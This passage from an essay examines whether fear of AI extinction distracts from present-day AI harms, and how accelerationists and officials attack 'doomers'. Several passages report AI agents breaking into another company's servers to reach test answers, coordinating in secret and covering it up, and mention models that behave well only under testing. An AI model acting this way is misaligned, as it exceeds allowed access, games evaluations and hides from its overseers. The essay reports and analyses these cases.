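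Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Connelly was then its director, so they had a stake in the matter. They argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors had no body of expertise that could rule out an AI catastrophe. They did not try to show that the danger was real. They compared the editorial with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had recommended delaying the launch because of the cold, but their managers overruled them.

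A fair objection to the last step of the argument is that thin evidence for extinction does not show that work to prevent it is worthless. Even thin evidence of an enormous loss can justify some spending, though how much depends on how thin the evidence is.

Jecker and colleagues give the fullest account of how attention gets diverted. They compare extinction warnings to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides the world is ending, and a stampede of frightened animals nearly runs into the sea. They argue that headlines about annihilation lead people to give the danger more weight than the evidence supports and to pay less attention to immediate threats. They add that many of the people making these predictions run or fund AI companies, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate on the ethics of their own products. *Sky-is-falling scenarios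 distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about the paper, accuses industry leaders of "monopolizing" the discussion and also blames the reporters who invite their predictions.

They are more moderate than this sounds. They want people to take existential risk from AI seriously alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, and to count AI's benefits too, such as two antibiotics researchers found with its help. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI development because it might end humanity while doing little about other things that might. But this is at least as good an argument for doing more about nuclear weapons as it is against halting AI development.

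Jecker and colleagues describe a plausible way for attention to shift but offer no measurement showing that it did. To show that ordinary harms trouble many people, they cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, of whom 58% said that AI tools could entrench bias in data and 55% that the tools could make fraud easier. The poll fits slightly awkwardly with their argument, because these scientists were still worried about bias in the year the extinction warnings peaked. However, it was about AI in science, so it is weak evidence about the general public in either direction.

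In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect a month after Coxon resigned, the science writer Philip Ball gives a good example of how such warnings can take over an interview. When Hinton backed Hubinger's 10% estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." In Ball's view, journalists and politicians have few ways to question technologists, and assume that the people who build a technology understand it best. He also cites Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". If Ball and Bender are right, the effect goes beyond the amount of coverage, because a reporter who regards the builders as the experts will call them about every AI story, including the ones about bias.

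Critics make the same case about lawmakers. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political energy in several jurisdictions is gathering around "future, speculative systems". Its examples include a British government task force on extreme risks, now part of the AI Security Institute, and the section of the European Union's AI Act on the risks of the most general models. But the essay concedes that the act also tries to regulate present harms. Brookings saw the opposite trend at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where policymakers moved away from existential risk.

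### Whose danger counts

Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, made an argument about justice that does not depend on whether evidence supports the fear of extinction. In a Slate interview, which *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* excerpts, she said that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries "on the cusp of climate catastrophe" were already at risk, and that AI systems threatened or damaged their existence. A person who loses a home or a job to a faulty automated decision may well feel that the danger is existential.

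She thinks that people who reserve their alarm for extinction are implicitly waiting until the most privileged person in the world is in danger too, as if harm to everyone else did not matter until then. She called this "another way of sitting on our hands".

This is persuasive as a description of politics. Governments often act quickly once powerful people can imagine themselves as victims, and extinction is the one AI harm that no one can buy their way out of. It also explains some of the anger in the dispute. Researchers who had spent years documenting wrongful arrests saw presidents and prime ministers take an interest in AI only when those leaders could be among the victims.

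It is less persuasive as a reason to rank extinction lower. Extinction would kill the low-wage workers too, and they have the least say over whether anyone takes the risk. Hardly anyone in AI safety argues that governments should wait before dealing with bias. Whittaker could answer that giving one danger priority has the same effect as telling victims of the other to wait. But this is true only if the two compete for the same money and time, so her answer again depends on the substitution rate.

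Jecker and colleagues add a philosophical argument in favor of people alive today, which is that people who never come to exist because AI ended humanity are not wronged. This is a serious objection to the longtermist arithmetic, but not to fear for the eight billion people already alive.

### Distraction on purpose and distraction as a side effect

In one version of the distraction argument, companies deliberately use talk of extinction to distract the public. BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reports the critics' theory that people fixated on the apocalypse will overlook the damage the companies are already doing. The companies reply that they are warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority now as well as later. In the BBC article, Bender described the companies as saying "look over here" so that people would ignore environmental destruction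 and labor exploitation (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

On the podcast with Duran in November 2026, Gebru said OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because of their coming stock market debuts and the defense contracts they wanted. She added that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to go public. An explanation that fits equally well whether a company goes public or not is hard to test.

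The other motive is legal. Gebru told Democracy Now! in October that AI executives were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". Courts already know how to handle a company that sells a faulty product, but if the company has created a superintelligence, lawmakers may decide they need new rules and ask its experts to help write them. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. She had made a similar point to The Markup, saying that describing models as intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

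These motives are plausible, but a motive is weak evidence of intent. Tobacco companies had a motive to hide the dangers of smoking, but the public learned from the companies' internal documents that they had done so. Similar evidence here would be a memo recommending extinction talk to draw attention away from a story about working conditions, or testimony from an employee who heard such a plan discussed. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, made a different accusation. According to Ball, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

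About a week after Coxon's resignation, the left-wing writer Richard Seymour published *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) in Jacobin. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he tries to explain how such warnings could still help a company. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defines it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

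The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, a warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is powerful, which makes it look worth an enormous investment. Second, the danger becomes a reason for careful people to build the technology, and for frightened people to fund them, on the argument that reckless people will build it otherwise. An investor can therefore take the warning as a reason to buy shares in the company that gives it most responsibly.

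Seymour points out in *The extinction pitch* (2026), a republished version of the essay, that apocalyptic claims have not hurt the companies' valuations, and cites a figure of $965 billion for Anthropic. This shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but not that they attracted any, since investors could also see that customers were paying for the product. A better test would compare companies that warn of extinction with similar companies that don't. The pitch also works only on investors who believe just part of it, because someone convinced that the product will probably kill everyone has no reason to expect to benefit from the dividends.

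Seymour's account of a security breach in July is less convincing. OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking skills for which OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards. Seymour writes that the models did what their instructions required and that "nothing went rogue". By his own description, though, they worked out that the answers to their test were on another company's server and got around the limits on their network access to reach them. Safety researchers worry about systems that pursue an assigned task by means their makers tried to block, as these models did. Seymour also says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. That may be so, but a system can do harm without goals of its own, as when a thermostat with a broken sensor overheats a house.

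Because he grants that the researchers are sincere, much of his essay argues the structural version, in which extinction talk distracts whatever its speakers intend. This version is much easier to defend because it requires no secret plan, only that news coverage is limited and that extinction makes a more exciting story than its rivals. Proof that someone like Coxon is honest would not refute it. Ball combines the two versions. He thinks the technology giants cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand, and did it so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

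Both versions still depend on what would have happened otherwise. A company's attempt to distract the public could fail, because readers who come to distrust it over extinction may start asking how it treats its workers. A sincere researcher could divert attention without meaning to, if a senator replaced a planned hearing on facial recognition with one on superintelligence.

The computer scientist Cal Newport describes a kind of neglect that does not depend on diverted attention. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that people who believe humanity's fate rests on winning a race to build the most powerful technology ever tend to care less about "the damage you inflict along the way". An executive who thinks this way may know all about the underpaid workers and still consider their treatment justified if it helps the company get there first.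 Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but his point would hold even if it weren't. However, it applies to believers who are building the technology, not to those who want everyone to stop.

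## The reply that both sets of concerns can advance together

The distraction argument rests on the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so more worry about extinction leaves less for present-day harms such as wrongful arrests. Some opponents reply only that nobody has shown this happens. Others also argue that work on either danger tends to help with both. For example, someone who learns that companies can't fully control their models has a new reason to want outside inspectors, who could also check for bias.

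### Does extinction talk have the effects critics describe?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, make the most systematic case that the diversion is unproven. Critics had mostly made the distraction argument in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, so Swoboda and colleagues wrote out a formal version themselves. It is about what extinction talk does to public life, whereas the four-step version is about scarce resources. It says that such talk

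- increases hype and investment,
- lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation,
- helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and
- leads politicians to focus their proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

According to this argument, extinction talk distracts from the harm AI does today if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present-day harms.

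Funding for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes pictures, did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than extinction talk does: the product attracted investors, and the rush to build more like it then frightened people. ChatGPT came out four months before the open letter calling for a pause, which fits their account, though the warnings could still have brought in more money later. Swoboda and colleagues add that new investment could pay for work on both current and future problems. That seems optimistic, because the investors were buying shares in companies that sell models.

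Swoboda and colleagues concede that company leaders are prominent in the debate but note that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks, so they attribute executives' influence to power and money. This explains why governments listen to executives, but not why some AI executives, unlike tobacco executives, advertise their product's dangers, which is the behavior critics want explained.

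Swoboda and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that companies worry about immediate embarrassments and would rather suppress talk of danger than exploit it. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had accused the company of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company can apologize for a bad product and still give speeches about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to demand more of it.

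The main example given for lawmakers is California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. His decisions show which bills became law, but not how legislators spent their time.

They find the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction may occur. For instance, someone focused on present-day harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic text from a training dataset, while someone focused on extinction might think this would achieve nothing.

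The paper has several weaknesses. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Its examples end in 2024, before the breakouts and stock market debuts of 2026, and much of its evidence that attention to present-day harms held up comes from a 2023 blog post. None of the four effects concerns a foundation choosing between grants or a student choosing a field, where diversion may be most likely. A lack of evidence that extinction talk distracts people also does not show that it has no such effect. Because Swoboda and colleagues do not examine the charge that extinction concern is a faith, a critic who thinks the fear is groundless could accept their analysis and still consider the money wasted.

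### How the two kinds of work could help each other

Economists call two goods complements when having more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink. Something similar could be true here. When a donor spends a dollar on existential risk, work on present-day harms loses *s* × *p* units of good, where *s* is again the substitution rate and *p* the good that a dollar of such work does. Now suppose the same dollar also does *k* units of good for people whom AI is already harming. Those people come out ahead whenever

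*k* > *s* × *p*.

At a substitution rate of 2%, *k* only has to be more than a fiftieth of *p*, but at 60% it has to be more than three fifths of *p*. Nobody has measured *k*, and it could be negative. If Gebru is right about OpenAI's history, money donated for beneficial AI helped start a race to build models that hurt people.

The best reason to think *k* is positive is that the two kinds of harm often have the same causes. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety researchers often diagnose a failure as a badly specified objective, while AI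 ethics researchers see a system that reproduces old inequalities. Both diagnoses are right about the hospital algorithm, and each suggests something to fix.

Commercial competition is another shared cause. A company hurrying to release a model before its rivals has less time to test it for bias or a tendency to deceive users. In the papers that discuss this race, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found broad agreement across both fields that it undermines precautions. The main disagreement is over whether companies and governments could make credible promises to slow down.

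Some critics of extinction concern argue from shared causes that hardly anyone needs to work on superintelligence. In what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, malice and poor oversight, which there are already good reasons to correct. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the potential disasters to learn which failings matter most, and may not be able to correct those failings well enough. For example, a hospital that checks its software for bias probably wouldn't notice a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

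Some remedies could address both sets of concerns. AI ethics researchers developed ways to audit systems for bias, along with standard documents that describe what is in a dataset or how a model performs. AI safety researchers write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An auditor with full access to a model could test both whether it treats loan applicants differently by race and whether it will help someone attack a power station. For either test, the auditor needs independence from the company and the legal power to publish unfavorable findings.

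Liability could also serve both sets of concerns. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives were trying to escape liability under existing laws, which should also trouble people who fear extinction. A company that has to pay for wrongful loan denials, and for the damage when its model breaks into someone's servers, has a reason to prevent both. But nobody can sue after an extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only by making companies pay for the smaller failures that come first.

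Remedies can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a system both robust and private than to achieve either alone. The hardest conflict may be over open models, which anyone can download and modify. AI safety researchers mostly worry that people will misuse them, while AI ethics researchers worry that keeping models closed gives a few companies too much control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as a good subject for joint research, and it probably is, but any government decision on whether to restrict such models will still disappoint some people.

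The last argument that the two sets of concerns are complements is that worry about one AI risk spreads to others. Someone who hears that AI agents have escaped their test environment seems unlikely to trust AI more to judge job applications. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested this idea in survey experiments. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI hype, has publicly admitted that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion from distraction in the coalitions that influence policy, and he thinks neither has happened. In his view, the two coalitions have benefited from each other since 2023, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

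Hostility to one set of concerns can also spread to the other. A politician who dislikes rules about bias may reject anything called "AI safety", including measures against loss of control. People who fear extinction therefore have some reason to avoid being associated with AI ethics, even if they agree with it.

### An argument on the left

On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation, two left-wing American publications responded to the alarm in nearly opposite ways. In The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that the choice between an AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centers and "AI war machines" while executives get very rich. In The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

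Futrelle relies heavily on an outside investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated the break-in and planned both the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Seymour's remark that "nothing went rogue" is hard to reconcile with the cover-up.

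But Futrelle's case for regulation does not depend on Cotra being right. He points out that criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at government websites or the controls of water filtration plants. A reader who thinks a machine takeover is impossible still has good reason to want rules for such agents.

He was frustrated that many progressive critics dismissed all this as marketing. He wrote that they never clearly explained how a former employee attacking a company on his way out could be marketing it. Seymour's idea of criti-hype might explain how Coxon's posts helped Anthropic, but it wouldn't make the posts untrue.

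Futrelle makes a good case that people who fear rogue AI and people who fear hackers should want many of the same rules. His argument applies less to the workers who label violent text or to the neighbors of a data center. A law that required companies to contain their agents would not raise anyone's wages, so Lennard could support it and still say that it leaves out the people she writes about.

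Other writers on the left also refused to choose between the two concerns. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and asks why private companies have so much power over the future. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is harsher in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, where he says liberals, journalists and academics are treating AI as the right once treated climate change: "The deniers are us." His comparison overstates how settled the evidence is, since scientists had measured the warming for decades, while AI experts still disagree enormously about extinction. "Denier" has much the same drawback as "cultist", because both words offer a reason why someone holds a view without showing that the view is wrong.

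Lennard's example of war machines is awkward for the claim that fear of future AI makes people ignore the present. Alex Turner, then an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months on that issue, as he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers had shot and killed at least two people, he began pressing Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. The campaign grew into an attempt to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google signed the deal anyway, and he resigned. According to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the contract allows the government to use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

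Turner's story also shows how little a shared concern can achieve, because worrying about both kinds of harm evidently doesn't make people willing to risk their jobs over either. In a longer account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he asked senior people with reputations for caring about AI ethics and safety to act, and nearly all declined.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

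Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are less interested in which field deserves priority than in how each field treats the other. They distinguish four modes:

- Radical confrontation: researchers try to discredit the other field or deny its legitimacy.
- Disengagement: researchers avoid the substance of the dispute and get on with their own work.
- Compartmentalized coexistence: the two fields share conferences and mention each other politely, but keep separate agendas.
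- Critical bridging: researchers set out where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together, without pretending that the disagreement has gone away.

To see how common each mode is, they had a language model score papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration scale measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. For example, a paper with high engagement and low integration counts as confrontation, and one that scores high on both scales counts as bridging.

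Of the 3,555 papers in the collection, 19 had no full text online. Of the rest, 95.4% were scored as disengaged, 72 as coexisting, 59 as bridging and 32 as confronting. The scoring was rough, and the researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores. A few papers could easily belong in a different small group, but moving them would hardly affect the disengaged majority.

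The two fields do share problems beyond opaque models and unreliable benchmarks, such as malicious use. They overlap most in trying to make AI follow human values. AI safety researchers have developed ways to train models on people's preferences, while AI ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are. About 31% of both the bridging and the confronting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers apply a safety method to a moral question, such as whose values a system should embody. Some of the confronting papers express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single target.

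Papers rarely reject particular risks or remedies outright. The researchers used a second language model to record each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discussed, covering the 163 papers that were not disengaged. Of 1,254 recorded stances, 71% were endorsements, 26% were conditional and just over 1% were rejections. This suggests that researchers in these fields disagree more about priorities than about whether specific dangers are real. The result is tentative, though, because nobody compared this model's judgments with independent human ones.

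The cooperation is also narrower than the list of shared problems suggests. None of the 59 bridging papers addresses how well models withstand attacks, a subject that 20% of the disengaged papers cover. Interest in auditing, a seemingly obvious joint project, comes mostly from AI safety. The theme that covers audits and public oversight appears in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety, but in only one of the 21 from AI ethics.

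Existing cooperation also depends on a small number of people, so it could shrink if a few of them changed careers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, and that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to almost 90%.

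Calling extinction concern a cult would fall under radical confrontation, because it casts doubt on whether the other side deserves a hearing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Gebru and Torres's paper as an example, for its argument that a focus on future threats obscures present-day harms. They also include insults aimed at AI ethics researchers, such as calling them "AI capability deniers" or dismissing their work as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

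They don't treat confrontation as always bad. It can reveal whose evidence is taken seriously and how money determines which questions seem worth asking. Much of Gebru's work on effective altruism does this, and it would lose nothing without the religious vocabulary. An AI safety researcher can respond to a claim about who sponsors a workshop, but can do little more than deny an accusation of belonging to a cult.

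### When bridging means absorption

Critics have good reason to distrust invitations to cooperate, because the richer side may end up setting the terms. Suppose a foundation that cares mainly about extinction offers grants for joint research on auditing. AI ethics researchers who need the money write proposals about dangerous capabilities and add a chapter on bias. After a few years the two fields are cooperating well, but on the questions that extinction researchers wanted to study.

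Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge versions of this problem. They warn that people may invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities, and that bridging the fields can weaken meaningful governance. They did not study funding, although they say that private money and lobbying may be among the main causes of confrontation. Kasirzadeh is now affiliated with Google DeepMind, and such industry ties make critics wary of calls for reconciliation. The affiliation doesn't discredit the data, which the researchers have published.

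Absorption can happen even without a grant. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among engineers that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. A joint project may therefore adopt the part of AI ethics that fits into code, such as a bias score, and drop the question that matters most to many AI ethics researchers, which is whether anyone should build the system at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to count work on bias and surveillance as AI safety raises the same worry, even if they meant it generously.

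Social pressure may also play a part. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes its skeptical writer meeting many friendly people at events on AI risk. The "true believers" among them made the writer's doubts seem like a failure of imagination, ignorance of the latest developments or even a lack of empathy. A newcomer with similar doubts can join the conversation fairly easily, but only by setting aside their main objection.

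The Effective Altruism Forum post *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* shows how the field can absorb a critic's idea on friendly terms. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a worker who has become a machine's assistant, when the machine was supposed to assist the worker. The post claims the idea for AI safety but rejects as fallacious his view that catastrophic risk is a marketing ploy. Borrowing a useful idea from someone who is wrong about something else isn't dishonest. From Doctorow's side, though, AI safety would be accepting his criticism of employers while discarding his criticism of the field itself.

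Turning down joint funding could also leave the victims of present-day harms worse off, if the researchers who study those harms are as short of money as Gebru says. AI ethics researchers could reasonably insist on controlling part of the budget, choosing some of the questions and publishing whatever they find. A good test of whether the joint program was a partnership or a takeover would be whether it renewed the grant of a researcher who concluded that the risk of extinction was overblown.

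## How accelerationists use the same label differently

Some people who would be glad to see AI ethics and AI safety both lose influence also use the word "cult". The best known is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI startups. In June 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website. He wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult and had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including Bankman-Fried. As Shin reported in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023), Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

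Andreessen's main evidence is a comparison with millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different. He quotes Wikipedia's definition and fills in the details in brackets. The transformation is the arrival of AI, and only bans or airstrikes on data centers can avert disaster (Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb illegal ones). The believers' reward is at least to have been right all along. This is close to Torres's comparison with religion and is equally weak evidence about the risk. Andreessen's better objection is that the fear is unscientific, because nobody says what would prove it wrong. It is fair to ask anyone who forecasts a catastrophe what would prove them wrong, but he offers no test for his own claim that AI will never develop goals of its own.

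Four months later, Andreessen (2023) widened the attack in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He declares his belief in accelerationism and says that a "demoralization campaign" against technology has operated for six decades under names that include "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He doesn't use the word "cult" there. He calls his opponents' beliefs "zombie ideas", says many of them descend from communism, and says the people who hold them deserve help.

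### The label reaches the government

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That November he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruists, according to Fortune's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He pointed to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication scholar, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors. He cited polling as a sign that the money had changed public opinion, since 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

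Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, "immediate harms" that the billionaires rarely discuss. If he is right, the donors are unlikely to have created most of the distrust. He also laughed off the comparison to a religion, saying he would like to see a cult dedicated to saving 50,000 lives a year.

The attacks multiplied after Coxon's resignation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected several from a single week in September. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. Sacks called it a panic in an interview for CBS News' *It's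 up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The posts were part of an organized effort, which Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies wanted to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

In these statements the officials spoke of an ideology, a panic and a hoax rather than a cult. Like the AI ethics critics' "faith" and "con", these words are hard to reconcile, because a hoaxer, unlike an ideologue, doesn't believe what he says.

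### The two accusations compared

| | AI ethics critics | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accused | Effective altruists, longtermists and the billionaires building AI, including accelerationists | "Doomers", their donors and Anthropic, and often AI ethics researchers too |
| What is said to be lost | Help for people whom AI already harms | Speed, economic growth and the lead over China |
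| Remedy | Hold companies liable under existing law and regulate systems already in use | Few new laws on AI, and prosecution of people who misuse it |
| How powerful AI will be | Far less powerful than its makers claim | Enormously powerful, but always a tool that people control |

Andreessen also attacks the people who make the distraction argument. In the a16z essay, he lists "AI safety expert" and "AI ethicist" among the professions whose members "are paid to be doomers". He treats concern about biased algorithms, hate speech and misinformation as a second kind of doom, and describes the people who raise it as thought police.

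He even reverses the distraction argument, claiming that worry about social harms branched off from the AI risk movement and partly took it over, to the frustration of people who feared that AI would kill everyone. As evidence, he says the term "AI safety" gave way to "AI alignment". But AI ethics did not begin as a branch of AI safety, and people who fear losing control of AI use "alignment" for their own work.

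The technology publication Pirate Wires (2023) had paired the same opponents two months earlier. It called Yudkowsky the bleakest of the "anti-AI" zealots but said he wrote cogently about the subject. It was harsher about Gebru, accusing her of opposing the pause letter because other people were getting the attention.

The AI ethics critics can name people who have been harmed, such as the man Detroit police wrongly arrested, whereas accelerationists mostly point to people whom faster AI development might save. In his manifesto, Andreessen says that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The number of deaths depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so his argument has something in common with the longtermist arithmetic he would presumably reject.

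He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins "global AI dominance". Sacks takes a similar view and, according to Fortune (2026), has equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the race. An internal White House memo also accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", according to *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post on the newsletter of the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement. Like the distraction argument, the memo's complaint is about misplaced priorities, but the people supposedly neglected are American families in general, whether or not AI has harmed them.

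The remedies are easiest to confuse, because both sides appeal to existing law. Gebru wants to use it against companies whose products hurt people, while Andreessen wants to use it against people who misuse those products. He says that hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that he knows of no harmful use of AI that isn't illegal. That may cover criminals who use chatbots, but it does not help much with a false facial recognition match, because the software company meant no harm and the police thought they were catching a thief. A lawsuit and a new rule changed Detroit's practice.

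Sacks objects most to laws that require permission in advance. In a March 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need permission from Washington before releasing models or selling advanced chips abroad. He told CBS that making the technology safe was up to its developers. Most AI ethics critics would consider leaving safety to developers the problem they are trying to fix.

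The last row of the table shows why the two camps need different answers. Bender doubts that a program trained on text can become a superhuman mind. Andreessen, by contrast, says in the June essay that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and in the manifesto he expects an "intelligence takeoff" and says engineers are "literally making sand think". He is unafraid because he thinks a machine cannot want anything, and he says AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. Evidence that models are becoming more capable therefore counts against Bender's view but has little bearing on Andreessen's.

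Sacks made a narrower version of the argument in August 2025. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed constant prompting and checking, as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The break-in at Hugging Face the following July makes this less reassuring, because the agents chose their own means. Seymour, who attacks the industry from the left, also compares a language model to a household appliance, so we can infer little about what a person wants the law to do from their belief that machines have no goals.

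### Believers in the critics' eyes

Gebru and Torres consider accelerationists and doomers part of the same religion, so an accelerationist who quotes them against the doomers is quoting critics of his own beliefs too. In the "same coin" thesis, the two groups are schools of one movement. Maréchal comes close to reversing Andreessen's accusation, because the cultists she describes are mainly the billionaires building AI. She sees their creed as half of what she calls technofascism, the other half being the Dark Enlightenment, a movement hostile to democracy.

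These critics can point to many passages in the manifesto. Andreessen takes the idea of a self-propelling "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, the philosopher who gave the Dark Enlightenment its name, and lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. He hopes for a population of 50 billion on Earth and many more on other planets. He calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", nearly the same comparison Farrell made as an insult. He says he expects neither utopia nor apocalypse, but one sympathetic reader who shared the manifesto asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

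Other critics of the industry consider Andreessen more of a salesman than a believer. The newsletter Disconnect responded to his June essay by noting that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. It said he had found a new story to tell after the crash.

Gebru and Torres count Ben Goertzel among the believers, as the leading modern Cosmist, but he has made accusations of his own. A week after Coxon resigned, Goertzel (2026) accused a network of doomers and effective altruists of "media manipulation" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt but said that Coxon had belonged to the network before he joined either company. That would be relevant to how the story reached so many people. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the warning, because someone who already feared AI may well take a job at an AI company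 to find out how bad things are.

### Capture and donors

Both camps allege regulatory capture, but they expect it to produce opposite laws. Andreessen borrows a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle, while bootleggers supported the ban because it gave them a business. He says the Baptists in the campaign for AI laws are sincere believers, and the bootleggers are people who would profit from the rules, such as executives who want protection from competitors. He cites the 2010 banking reform as a warning. Its supporters hoped to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the same banks are now much larger.

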